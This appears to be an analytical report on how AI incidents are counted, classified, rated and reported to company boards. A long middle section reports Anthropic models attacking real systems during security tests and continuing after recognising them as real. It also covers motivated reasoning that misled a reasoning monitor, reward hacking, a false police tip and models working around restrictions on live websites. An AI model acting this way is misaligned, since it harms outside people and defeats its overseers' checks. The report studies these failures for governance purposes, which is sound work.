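AI systems tend to repeat their mistakes. A bot that invents refund terms for one customer will probably do so for the next customer who asks the same question. McGregor and colleagues introduced the "variant" because editors could not keep up if they had to write a new record each time. A variant is an incident with the same causes, similar harms and the same AI system as one already in the database. Editors can file it under the original incident with an extra number.

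The choice of what to count as one incident can affect the total more than all other choices combined. In July 2026, the chat platform Discord's automated moderation system reportedly banned more than 8,000 users wrongly over harmless images. Atherton's roundup lists this as one incident, number 1585. It also lists at least six separate incidents involving Waymo robotaxis. In one, a robotaxi blocked an ambulance, and in another, a robotaxi caught fire after driving over a firework. Both choices are sensible, since the bans seem to have had a single cause and the robotaxi events differed. But if editors had counted each wrongful ban as an incident, the Discord bans would have outnumbered all other incidents in the database by about five to one.

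For the invented company, grouping the 270 incidents by root cause produces a list of 12 causes. An engineering team may find that list much more useful than 270 tickets, because each item is something to fix. But the number of causes can be a misleading measure of progress. If the team fixes the six easiest causes, which produced only 20 of the 270 incidents, the number of causes halves to 6, while the number of incidents falls by 7%, to 250. The number of causes also wouldn't change if twice as many customers used the bot and it did twice as much harm.

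The count also depends on where one cause ends and another begins. The table gives five causes for the hallucinated features, perhaps one for each area of the product that the bot gets wrong. An engineer who thought all five came from the model's general tendency to make things up would count one cause, and the total would fall from 12 to 8.

Atherton and McGregor let editors record an event as a new incident, instead of a variant of an existing one, if merging the two would hide differences in who was involved or how institutions responded. Editors may also record both a whole campaign and one event within it, if each record is useful to readers on its own. A researcher who counts the records will then count that event twice.

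### Cases that editors find hard to count

*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2025) identifies four difficulties, which concern repetition, time, harms spread across many people, and missing facts. The paper reviews the database, which held just over 750 incidents at the time, and two classification schemes that researchers had applied to part of it.

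Some incidents have no clear beginning or end. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Paeth and colleagues could not establish exactly when the algorithm entered the process. They had as much trouble saying when the harm ended, since many of the children went into foster care. Whether to count the scandal as one incident or one per family is also debatable.

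A company that reports by quarter faces a smaller version of this problem. Suppose a support bot starts giving out the wrong refund terms in February, and staff notice in May. The company could count the incident in the first quarter, when the harm began, or in the second, when staff found out. The database's editors would use the earlier date. A company that did the same would have to revise its first-quarter figure upwards after the board had seen it.

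A large group can be harmed even when nobody can identify an individual victim. One incident in the database concerns a report that YouTube disproportionately recommended election fraud videos to people who already doubted the election result. Paeth and colleagues are unsure whether any single viewer was harmed, but the database records such cases because of the danger to society. Similarly, a company's hiring tool might rank older applicants slightly lower than equally good younger ones. No single rejection would prove this, so a count of confirmed individual harms could stay at zero for years.

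Some facts about an incident may be unavailable because logs are incomplete or were destroyed, and nobody can observe what would have happened without the AI. Paeth and colleagues argue that legally required reporting would not change this. One of the two classification schemes, which researchers had applied to 188 incidents, deals with the problem by marking each technical detail as "known" or "potential". The invented company could similarly report 37 confirmed and 233 possible incidents, instead of choosing between 37 and 270.

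The other scheme, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, sorted 214 incidents by type of harm. Its designers repeatedly refined the definitions and examples so that annotators would agree more often. This reduced the disagreements but did not eliminate them, partly because the annotators had different cultural and personal backgrounds. Two reviewers at the same company could therefore apply the same rules to the same 1,000 tickets and count different numbers of incidents.

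### What falls into "other"

Lists of categories go out of date. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a scheme based on technology from before the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other". Updating the list solves this but makes it harder to compare one year with the next.

Suppose the invented company wrote its menu of incident categories in 2023, with options for false information, offensive content, bias, privacy and "other". Staff would probably file most of the 100 unauthorised agent actions under "other", along with whatever else didn't fit. The total would be correct, but a chart of incidents by category would not show the board any agent incidents. If the company then added a category for them, the charted number of agent incidents would jump from zero to about 100 in a month when the agents' behaviour hadn't changed.

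Searching public databases by title alone can also make incidents involving AI agents look rare. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) started from 3,754 records in the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, another collection of AI incidents and controversies. Only 36 records had the word "agent" in the title, and six incidents appeared in both collections, which left 30 distinct incidents. The researchers then searched for the names of 98 agent products and for records tagged "agentic", checked the results against the original news reports, and ended up with 695 incidents.

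The label "agent" can also be applied too broadly. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to use it only when the evidence shows that a system carried out several consequential steps, such as changing an account or deleting files. It isn't enough that a company markets its chatbot as an agent. The label is part of the guide's expanded vocabulary, but editors who revise an old record for another reason don't have to add missing labels. Part of any apparent rise in agent incidents may therefore come from better labelling of new records.

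Mills (2026), in *75% of Businesses Report AI Failures, Breaches, and Bias*, reports that the database added 179 incidents between August and October 2026, and that the largest category covered agents acting on external systems without authorisation. Three months earlier, the group for agents and cybersecurity had 11 of 148 incidents. Agents may well be causing more harm, but some of the increase may reflect timing, because Atherton had already noted that several agent cases from late July would appear only in the next batch.

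Classifications designed for agents record details that a general form leaves out. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) requires each entry to give the agent's role, its degree of autonomy, the tools it could use, how the problem started and whether the safeguards held. It then assigns one or more failure mechanisms from a list published by OWASP, a software security non-profit. It explicitly marks entries that don't fit the list, so readers can see how much the list fails to cover.

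The details matter because an agent's failure usually takes several steps. A chatbot can produce an offensive sentence in one step, whereas an agent plans, calls tools, reads its memory and changes other systems. Pustozerova and colleagues, who drew on input from 23 experts, recommend describing the whole sequence, including what the agent read from and wrote to its memory. A report on PocketOS would then record that the agent went from a test environment to live data before it deleted anything. A form that recorded only "database deleted" would omit the step at which a permission check could have stopped the agent.

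Logging each step of a sequence separately can also inflate the count. If an agent uses an account without permission, copies a file and sends it to the wrong person, one employee might log one incident and another might log three. The invented company's 100 unauthorised agent actions could then become 300, even though the agents did nothing different. The company would need to state whether it counts individual actions or whole episodes.

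### Whether known limitations should count

Companies have good reasons to keep routine errors out of an incident log. If staff spent 15 minutes writing up each of the 1,000 failures, this would take 250 hours a month, more than a full-time job. The 20 agent actions confirmed to have caused harm would make up 2% of the entries, and a busy reviewer could easily overlook them. Sidhu and colleagues raise the same concern about wider legal reporting duties, which would burden both companies and the authorities who have to read the reports.

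Many providers also tell users that their chatbots can make mistakes. An engineer could fairly argue that an error within the expected range is part of how the product works, and that "incident" should mean something unexpected. Atherton and McGregor similarly exclude ordinary malfunctions, but they judge them by their consequences rather than by whether they were expected. They exclude hallucinations that stay in testing or private drafts, and they don't count a service outage merely because thousands of people noticed it. They advise keeping the threshold low enough to include harms much less serious than severe injury, but high enough to leave out "every software defect or inconvenience".

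Excluding known limitations altogether is a problem because they keep doing harm. Lawyers have known for years that language models invent citations. Yet 19 of the 148 incidents in Atherton's roundup concern the reliability of legal filings, journalism and other formal documents, and many of them involve invented citations or quotations. The 19 include an emergency bankruptcy motion from the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell that reportedly contained AI-generated errors. Under the database's rules, an invented case is a product error if a lawyer catches it in a draft, but an incident once it reaches the court. The model makes the same mistake either way, so anyone who wants to prevent these incidents would benefit from knowing how common the product errors are.

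A narrow rule can also hide a large change in how often a limitation appears. Suppose hallucinated features double from 700 to 1,400 a month, and 1% still cause confirmed harm. The company's count of confirmed harms rises from 37 to 44, which could be chance. If the company excludes known limitations, the count stays at 30 in both months. The bot is inventing features twice as often, but the incident figures give the board little or no reason to ask about it. Paeth and colleagues point out that when millions of people use a language model, even a small rate of hallucination can affect thousands of them.

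The case for narrow categories is a strong argument against writing a full report on every error, but a much weaker one against counting errors. Recording repeated errors as variants would let the company count them without writing a full report on each. It could keep a single record called "support bot invents product features", put someone in charge of it and update a monthly tally, which software could help to produce. Staff would open a separate incident only when an invented feature harmed a customer. The 700 failures would then take up one line of the risk report, where readers would easily notice a rise to 1,400.

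## How Anthropic reclassified its 2026 evaluation incidents

A company can change a label after publishing it. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave three accounts of why its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. In the first, it mainly blamed an operational failure, meaning people had set up or supervised the tests badly. In the later accounts, it added an alignment failure, meaning the models had behaved in ways it did not want. Engineers can fix an operational failure by closing a network connection, but a model with an alignment problem may behave just as badly in its next task.

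### Incidents that nobody had noticed

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, which the OECD's monitor later classified in two different ways. The incident prompted Anthropic to begin reviewing its own security tests two days later. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes a search of 141,006 past test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. The search found three incidents, the earliest from April, each affecting a different organisation. The incidents involved six runs, four of which were against the same target and counted as one incident.

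The tests were "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to retrieve secret information from another machine. Irregular, an outside firm that evaluates AI models, built the test environments. Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the two companies had misunderstood each other about the setup, and Claude did have access. Neither company noticed, and neither did the two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach.

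Anthropic found the incidents quickly once it looked for them. It began its review on a Thursday, stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day, and had identified the three incidents by Friday. Some of the evidence had been in stored transcripts since April.

The search also missed some runs with internet access. Anthropic found them in August while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and they contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, reports that the company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and that review found the same four incidents and no others "of similar or worse severity".

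### The July label

In July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", but conceded that there was no sharp line between the two. A harness is the software that runs a model through a test. Anthropic reasoned that it had told the models to attack a simulated target and had wrongly told them they were offline, so they had, "arguably reasonably", mistaken real systems for part of the exercise.

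Some facts in the same document don't fit this label well, so the July account was never purely operational. In all four of its runs, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote in its reasoning that the target was a real system and continued the attack. Claude Mythos 5 considered early on that it might be on the real internet, where its plan would be wrong, but then concluded that it was in a simulation. Anthropic said Mythos 5's conduct fell short and that it would focus more training on this behavior.

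The third model, an internal research prototype, stopped its attack after concluding that the target was real. It was also the newest of the three, and Anthropic cited its behaviour as one reason for "cautious optimism".

Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* carries a correction stating that, according to Anthropic, the models did not "escape" their test environment. The correction was fair because the connection was already open, but it also shifted the emphasis from the models to the setup.

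### What changed in August and September

On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, reported that Mythos 5 had also taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during its tests. AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, so a misconfiguration could not explain these actions. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test's intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations.

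That is 21% of runs, whereas the six runs Anthropic found in July were about one in 23,500 of those it searched. The two rates aren't directly comparable because the tests were different. The runs Anthropic searched were ones in which Claude could have got online, whether or not it did, so dividing by their total could make the behaviour look far rarer than it is when a model has internet access.

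Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that OpenAI had a very similar incident in a test with Irregular. A source told Axios that these tests had internet access to make them realistic, but that the companies had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. The testing arrangements were probably part of the cause, since two developers had the same trouble with the same partner.

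On 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents to an operational security failure and two alignment issues. One was motivated reasoning, in which the models may have interpreted signs that the internet was real in a way that let them keep treating it as simulated. The other was a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic still thought its false statement about internet access had contributed.

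In September, after its researchers had run several experiments on the transcripts, Anthropic withdrew part of its July reasoning. It said it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

In one test, researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from its incident in isolation. The copies judged 79% of these items to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly reached that conclusion in its written reasoning for only about 1% of its actions. The model could evidently recognise the evidence, but it interpreted it differently during the task.

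In another experiment, the researchers replayed the Mythos 5 run from a chosen point and edited the information the model received. When the model was about to commit to its plan, they gave it stronger evidence that the internet was real. The share of replays in which it acknowledged that possibility rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead in about 45% of replays with or without the stronger evidence. If a mistaken belief had been the main cause, correcting it should have stopped the model more often. The model abandoned its original route only when the researchers told it unambiguously that it was dealing with a live system.

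Replays also weakened one of the reasons for optimism in July. The internal research model had stopped on its own in the original run, but it continued the attack in most of the replays, so its stopping may have been luck. Opus 4.7 was more responsive to clues that nobody had authorised the attack, and it went ahead much less often when the researchers added them.

Anthropic kept its operational explanation and still believed that none of the incidents would have happened if the test environments had been offline as intended. Both explanations can be correct, since the open connection gave the models access to real systems and their own behaviour determined what they did there. Broad permissions and an agent's decision similarly both contributed to the database deletion in the PocketOS incident.

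The July explanation continued to appear in the press after the September report. The Next Web's article on that report, *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, summed up the cause as "the environment lied to the model by accident, and the model believed it", which is close to the claim about belief that Anthropic had just withdrawn.

### Which remedies went with each label

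| Date | Explanation | Changes to test environments and monitoring | Changes to training and alignment testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 July | Mainly operational | Check internet connections, monitor tests more closely, vet outside testers | More training on the kind of conduct seen in Mythos 5 |
| 31 August | Operational, plus two alignment issues | Block attempts to leave a test as they happen, no internet by default, state the limits in every prompt | Pause riskier training environments, tighten the rules for dismissing warnings |
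| 9 September | Two forms of misalignment, with an open connection | Make monitors harder for a model's reasoning to mislead | Test for these behaviours before release, expand alignment training, fix or remove flawed training environments |

The changes to test environments made sense under any of the labels, but they would not have been enough. A correctly configured network does not stop a model from misbehaving when someone deliberately gives it internet access, as AISI did. Training would not have been enough either. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time in a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, and that two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, still did so about 30% of the time.

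The choice of explanation also affects how well monitoring works. Anthropic tested a new monitor that checks a model's reasoning after the event for sabotage or extreme recklessness. It would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model kept writing that it was in a simulation, which led the monitor to rule out real harm. Anthropic had made much the same mistake in its July analysis by accepting the model's own account of where it was. A separate monitor that blocks actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour.

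The August account also describes a large reallocation of staff, which began in early April, more than three months before Anthropic found any of the incidents, and so was not a response to them. Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, took some researchers off model training and paused most new product features. Most teams had met the conditions for returning to their old work by early summer. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) covers the reassigned teams alongside measures that the company took after the incidents, so a reader could easily mistake the reallocation for one of those measures.

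It therefore can't show that a new label led the company to commit more people. If anything, it shows that a big security effort can miss a particular kind of risk. Anthropic acknowledged that the work had missed its evaluations, "third-party evaluations above all", where the incidents happened.

### Warnings that reviewers dismissed

Some of the training changes addressed problems Anthropic had known about for months. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks in a training environment and earns rewards for succeeding. If the environment is flawed, the model can learn to earn rewards by cheating, which researchers call reward hacking. Anthropic used automated monitors to flag such environments, and a person then had to check each flag. By spring 2026 the company was producing environments faster than it could vet them.

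In April, Anthropic froze changes to its production environments for about a month. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration, and reinstated those only after repairs. However, it said human reviewers had sometimes dismissed flagged environments as false positives, which left flawed environments in training for longer. It did not say how often this happened.

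Dismissing a flag as a "false positive" is also a classification, and a mistaken dismissal affects more than the environment in question. Suppose a monitor flags 100 environments, 80 of which are flawed. If reviewers dismiss 30 of the flags, including 10 correct ones, their records will show a false positive rate of 30% instead of 20%. The monitor then looks less accurate than it is, which gives busy reviewers a reason to dismiss the next flag more quickly.

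Anthropic suspects that flawed training environments contributed to the incidents. To test this, its researchers trained a model on 80 real environments that were open to cheating. In simulations, this model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. The same model before this training, and several publicly available Claude models, did not misbehave to the same degree. The experiment shows that such training can produce this kind of behaviour, but not that it caused the actual incidents. Anthropic also found no single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning.

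### The October disclosures

On 9 October Anthropic disclosed a further group of cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In these cases, Claude got round restrictions or took actions it should not have taken on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. The company said the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than the earlier incidents.

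In one of the incidents, Claude submitted a false police tip. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to make up and perform example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. It filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, indicating that it might have information about one of them. The website's records listed the tip as spam, and it never reached the police, who learned of it only when Anthropic contacted them.

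CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* reports that Anthropic notified the police on 7 October, 81 days after the tip. Landymore (2026), in *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*, reports that the department complained that the company did not inform it for months. Much of the delay may have come before Anthropic knew of the tip. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, cites a TechCrunch report that the company took over two months to discover it. If that is right, detection took at least 62 of the 81 days and telling the police took at most 19, so quicker detection would have helped much more than quicker notification.

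Whether a case like this tip is reported also depends on the threshold. Claude submitted the tip three days before OpenAI's disclosure, so it predates all of Anthropic's announcements about its own incidents. The September statement that there were no other cases "of similar or worse severity" could be accurate even if cases like this one remained undisclosed. A count of confirmed harms might omit the tip, but the tip would probably qualify as a near harm under the AI Incident Database's rules, because a spam label unrelated to Claude's safeguards stopped it.

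According to Fortune, Anthropic classified most of the October cases as "persistence", which means that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task, instead of stopping. This resembles what the September report called recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when that could cause harm. The milder term may be appropriate if the October cases were less serious, but anyone who counted the two terms separately could miss that they describe similar behaviour.

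This time the company announced both kinds of remedy. It was changing its training to make such behaviour less likely, and *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company had cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

### Normal revision or convenient first label

The change between July and September could be an ordinary revision. Anthropic published its first account a week after starting its search, said that the account reflected its current understanding, and promised updates. The AISI case, the replays and the other experiments came later. The July document also included the facts that fitted its label least well, such as one model continuing to attack a target after identifying it as real. A company trying to hide an alignment problem would be unlikely to disclose that. Anthropic was also already discussing an outside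 review with METR.

The less generous reading is that Anthropic first chose the less troubling cause. An open network connection is embarrassing but easy to close, and it implies little about the models that customers use. The July label also appears in a list of differences between Anthropic's incidents and OpenAI's, where a milder explanation made Anthropic look better. Anthropic also did not need new experiments to know that a model's statements about its beliefs can be unreliable.

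On balance, the published record fits an honest revision better, though Anthropic was more confident in its first label than the evidence justified. The shift in concern between models supports this. In July, Opus 4.7's behaviour was the most obviously troubling, because it carried on after identifying its target as real. By September, Anthropic was most worried about Mythos 5, whose repeated statements that it was in a simulation had seemed to excuse it. The company needed the experiments to discover how little those statements explained. But people doing an honest analysis in a hurry can still lean towards the more comfortable answer, so both readings could be true.

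The documents don't show who chose the July wording, what other explanations the staff discussed, or whether the new label caused the new remedies. The August account describes changes that Anthropic had made over the previous month, so the company was acting on a broader explanation before it published one. It had begun overhauling its training environments in April and might have continued whatever the incidents were called.

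Nearly all of the evidence comes from Anthropic. Its agreement with METR initially lasts eight weeks and can be extended. It gives METR access to transcripts and to employees, who may share confidential information. METR could ask staff what they believed in July and compare their answers with what the company published. Even clear answers would not show how often companies' first labels favour the easier explanation, because companies that never revisit their labels leave no revisions to study.

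## What severity levels and summary reports show to leadership

The severity level that staff give a labelled AI incident largely determines when executives hear about it. Executives usually hear immediately about the most serious incidents and learn about the rest from summaries, if at all.

### How staff set a severity level

A severity rating normally depends on how bad the harm is, how many people it affects, whether it can be undone and how long the incident lasts. Incidents often score high on some of these factors and low on others. Suppose a company scores each factor from 1 to 5 and takes the average. Its bot gives 50,000 customers slightly wrong opening hours for a month, which scores 1 for harm, 1 for irreversibility, 5 for people affected and 5 for duration, an average of 3. Then the bot gives one customer dangerous medical advice, and within minutes she suffers a permanent injury.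 That scores 5 for harm, 5 for irreversibility, 1 for people affected and 1 for duration, which also averages 3. If the company used the highest score instead, both incidents would get a 5, and executives would receive equally urgent messages about the opening hours and the injury.

The right rating can also change as facts come in. When the coding agent wiped PocketOS's database and backups, the loss must have looked permanent, but Railway later helped recover data. Someone rating the deletion on the first day would probably have chosen a higher level than someone rating it a week later, and either rating could end up in the quarterly figures. Gomez and colleagues break reversibility into four questions: whether people can contain the incident, regain control of the system, restore its technical state and repair the effects on society. A company can restore a deleted database from a copy,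 but it can't undo the disclosure of a client's medical history to a stranger.

Risk also depends on the user. A chatbot that agrees with a delusion poses a much greater risk to a user with psychosis than to a novelist trying out a plot. Gomez and colleagues point out that AI developers already try to detect users' ages and signs of mental-health risk but don't use these assessments in severity ratings.

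Some schemes rate severity by a single factor, such as how long an incident takes to contain. IBM (2026) surveyed 2,000 senior technology executives, whose organisations had an average of 54 AI agent incidents in the previous year. Respondents rated 17% of these as high severity, which IBM describes as taking more than four hours to contain. The data exposure at Meta lasted nearly two hours, so it would not have qualified, although Meta rated it at its second-highest level. A company that used IBM's definition and told its executives only about high-severity incidents would report about nine of the 54.

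Many companies could not predict how long an AI incident would last, so any early severity rating they based on duration would be a guess. In a 2026 poll of European professionals by ISACA, an association for people who work in IT audit, security and risk, 59% did not know how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system after a security incident. Only 21% said it would take half an hour or less.

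### Thresholds in the EU's rules for financial firms

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires banks, payment firms and other financial companies to report major technology incidents to the authorities. It isn't an AI law, but it shows how a severity scheme can use numbers instead of words such as "serious". The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) sets the thresholds, of which these are the main ones:

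| Criterion | An incident meets the threshold if |
|---|---|
| Clients and transactions | It affects more than 10% of the clients using the service, more than 100,000 clients, or more than 10% of average daily transactions |
| Reputation | The media cover it, or different clients complain repeatedly |
| Duration | It lasts more than 24 hours, or stops a service that supports critical functions for more than two |
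| Geography | It has an impact in at least two EU countries |
| Data | It compromises data in a way that harms the firm's business objectives or its ability to comply with regulation |
| Cost | It costs the firm more than €100,000, or probably will |

An incident is major if it affects critical services and meets two of these thresholds. A malicious break-in that could lead to data losses is major even if it meets none of them. If an AI agent gets into the same systems by mistake, there is no obvious malice, so the firm might not have to report the intrusion unless it also meets two thresholds.

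The limit of 100,000 clients exists because 10% of a very large bank's customers is a lot of people. A bank with 5,000 clients exceeds the 10% limit when 501 are affected, while a bank with five million exceeds it only at 500,001. If the larger bank's chatbot misinformed 50,000 people, the incident would still fall below both limits.

Under the reputation criterion, an incident's severity can depend on whether the press covers it. DPD's swearing chatbot would have met that threshold as soon as newspapers reported on it, but it would have met no severity threshold if the customer had simply closed the chat window.

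DORA also requires firms to treat recurring small incidents as one major incident if they have occurred at least twice within six months, have the same apparent root cause and would together count as major. Firms must check for such groups every month, although the rule exempts the smallest companies and some others. The Commission reasoned that repeated incidents may reveal serious weaknesses in how a firm manages risk.

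*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024) sets a similar rule for cloud providers, online marketplaces, search engines and social networks. It adds up only financial losses, so a thousand small errors that embarrassed users without costing the company much would still be counted separately.

### Two hundred small failures with one cause

Suppose a bank's support bot starts telling customers that they can repay a loan early without a fee. The bank has no such option. Between January and March, 200 customers rely on the bot's answer, and the bank waives the fee each time, losing €600. Staff recognise and record every case as an AI incident. The bank sets severity by the loss from each incident:

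| Level | Loss | Who hears about it |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Under €1,000 | The support team |
| Medium | €1,000 to €9,999 | The head of department |
| High | €10,000 to €100,000 | The executive in charge of risk |
| Critical | Over €100,000 | The board |

Each case costs the bank €600, so the support team follows the rules, gives all 200 a low rating and closes them. The bank has lost €120,000 in total, which is enough for a critical rating, but nobody above the support team knows about the loss.

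Now suppose the bank adds up incidents with the same cause at the end of each month. If there were 60 cases in January and 70 in each of the next two months, total losses would reach €36,000 by the end of January, €78,000 by the end of February and €120,000 by the end of March. The executive in charge of risk would hear about the problem after one month, and the board after three. If the executive had the bot fixed straight away, the bank would avoid the remaining €84,000 in losses and the board would never need to hear about the problem.

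DORA's method would also combine the cases. Together they would meet the cost threshold, and repeated complaints from different customers could meet the reputation threshold. DORA itself might not apply, because it was written with outages and cyberattacks in mind, and a false answer from a bot that is otherwise running normally may not count as a technology incident. Any company could still use the method for its own reports.

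Adding up the costs works only if someone recognises that the cases belong together. If support staff had filed half of the 200 cases under "fee dispute" and half under "incorrect loan information", each group would have cost €60,000, enough to be reported to the executive but not to the board.

Gomez and colleagues found the same weakness in real cases. Their scheme for deciding which AI incidents need international coordination includes a step that groups incidents by root cause. They tested it on ten incidents, including one in which users of Grok, xAI's chatbot, created about 6,700 sexualised images of people without their consent every hour at the peak. They rated a single image 2 or 3 on a five-level severity scale, and the whole pattern 4 or 5. Escalation required at least level 4, so the case qualified because of the grouping step.

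Even after grouping, the deepfakes did not reach level 4 in any single category of harm when the researchers compared them with the scale's written descriptions. They scored 3 in several categories, but the scale had no way to combine those scores. Such a scale can miss an incident that does moderate harm to people's privacy, dignity and mental health, even when all the victims are counted together. The researchers acknowledge that other assessors might have judged some of the ten incidents differently.

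### From the log to the board paper

The bank's risk team turns its incident log into a dashboard, a page of charts that managers can check at any time. It also keeps a risk register, a list of the main things that could go wrong, each with an owner and a score. Every quarter it uses both to write a paper of a few pages for the board, which does not receive the log itself.

Suppose the log for the quarter holds 240 AI incidents, of which 230 are rated low, seven medium, two high and one critical. The bank rates related incidents separately, so the 200 loan cases are among those rated low.

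| Document | What a reader sees of the 200 loan cases | What a reader can no longer see |
|---|---|---|
| Incident log | 200 entries, each with the conversation and the €600 loss | Anything staff did not write down |
| Dashboard | Most of a bar marked "low: 230" | The shared cause and the €120,000 total |
| Risk register | One line, "AI gives customers wrong information" | The number of cases |
| Board paper | Nothing, because it describes only the three incidents rated high or critical | That the problem exists |

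A risk register's scoring can push such a problem further down the list. Companies often score likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiply the two. Wrong answers about loans are almost certain, but each one does little harm, so they score 5 × 1 = 5. A large data leak is unlikely but disastrous, so it might score 2 × 5 = 10. If the leak has a 2% chance of happening each quarter and would cost €2 million, its expected cost is €40,000 a quarter, a third of what the loan answers cost. The comparison is misleading because it scores the impact of one wrong answer instead of a quarter's worth, though the board may reasonably worry more about losing €2 million at once.

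Near misses tend to drop out of the reporting process early, because a form that covers losses leaves little to record. Gomez and colleagues describe how security researchers got into an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in under three minutes and obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens. The actual harm rated 2 or 3 in severity, but Gomez and colleagues estimate that attackers could have raised it to 4 or 5. A company that recorded only actual harm would count this incident in the same chart bar as many routine ones.

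Summaries also leave out uncertainty. Suppose an engineer at a large bank thinks a faulty AI system affected about 80,000 clients, but some logs are missing and the true number could be between 50,000 and 150,000. Under DORA, firms must estimate the number when they can't count it. If the engineer enters 80,000, the incident falls below the threshold of 100,000, and a reader of the dashboard can't tell that the true number might well be above it.

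Dashboards often leave out exposure too, meaning how much the system is used. Suppose the bank moves half its customers to human agents, and the bot's conversations fall from 400,000 a quarter to 200,000. If low-severity incidents drop from 230 to 180, the chart shows an improvement, even though incidents per 10,000 conversations have risen from 5.75 to 9.

IBM's figures for AI agents show how hard a count is to interpret without this information. IBM reports that organisations that built controls into their AI systems had 25% fewer incidents, and that they ran 16 times as many agents as organisations that relied on manual governance. If both figures compare the same two groups, the first group had about 95% fewer incidents per agent (0.75 ÷ 16 ≈ 0.05). Better controls may explain part of that difference. But IBM counted an event as an incident only if a person had to correct it, so the count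 would leave out any failure that an automatic control fixed by itself. IBM also sells AI governance software, so it has a reason to present such controls favourably.

### What executives say reaches them

IBM's *Eight in Ten EMEA Enterprises Escalate AI Incidents to Board or C-Suite* (October 2026) reported that 80% of surveyed executives said an AI-related incident had reached their board or top executives in the past year. The question covered agent failures, data exposure, mistaken decisions by AI and security breaches. The polling firm Censuswide surveyed 3,221 executives between 14 and 24 September, according to Nordqvist's *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds* (2026). All worked for organisations with at least 1,000 employees, in six European countries, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

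The 80% shows only that at least one AI incident reached the top, not what share of incidents did. IBM's earlier survey found an average of 54 agent incidents. If every organisation had 54 incidents a year, and each had an independent 3% chance of reaching the board or top executives, about 81% of organisations would have at least one that did (1 − 0.97⁵⁴ ≈ 0.81), even though 97% of incidents would never get there. This is not an estimate of the true share, because the two surveys covered different people and real organisations vary widely, but it shows that the 80% is compatible with leaders missing nearly all incidents.

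The wording makes the threshold easy to meet. An incident that a chief technology officer dealt with alone counts as having reached a top executive, even if no other director heard of it. The poll is also biased in the other direction, because executives can't report incidents that nobody told them about.

Of the organisations where an incident had reached leadership, 40% (32% of the whole sample) changed an AI governance policy or framework in response. Nordqvist notes that the others may have fixed the problem in other ways, such as retraining staff or changing the software. Minor errors, such as a bot getting a fee wrong, do not always require a new policy.

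Of all respondents, 37% said their organisation had a formal, board-reviewed figure for the financial risk created by gaps in its AI governance. For the other 63%, the board may see the number of incidents but no figure for what they could cost. The survey also found that 98% of organisations had assigned responsibility for AI risk at board level, but there was little agreement about who answers for an agent's mistakes. Only 17% chose the most common answer, the chief information or technology officer. If staff don't know who is responsible, they can't use a severity level to escalate an incident "to the responsible executive".

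BSI, the British standards body, also published figures on AI failures, in a study that Mills dates to October. According to a summary in BSI's report *Human by Design* (2026), the study found that 75% of organisations had experienced an AI failure in the past year and 38% had an AI governance programme. The summary does not define a failure. *Human by Design* draws on a poll of 1,287 business leaders in nine markets, but does not attribute the 75% to that poll. BSI sells certification and training, so it too benefits from concern about weak governance.

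Together, the BSI and IBM figures would imply that more organisations had an AI incident reach leadership (80%) than had an AI failure at all (75%), which can't be true of the same organisations. The figures probably conflict because the surveys asked different people different questions, and IBM's covered only large employers. The share with a governance programme may have grown from 24%, the figure Infosecurity Magazine's *BSI Warns of Looming AI Governance Crisis* gives for BSI's 2025 research, which polled more than 850 senior business leaders. A governance programme could be anything from a written policy to a team that reviews every incident, so neither governance figure shows how many companies have severity levels that work.

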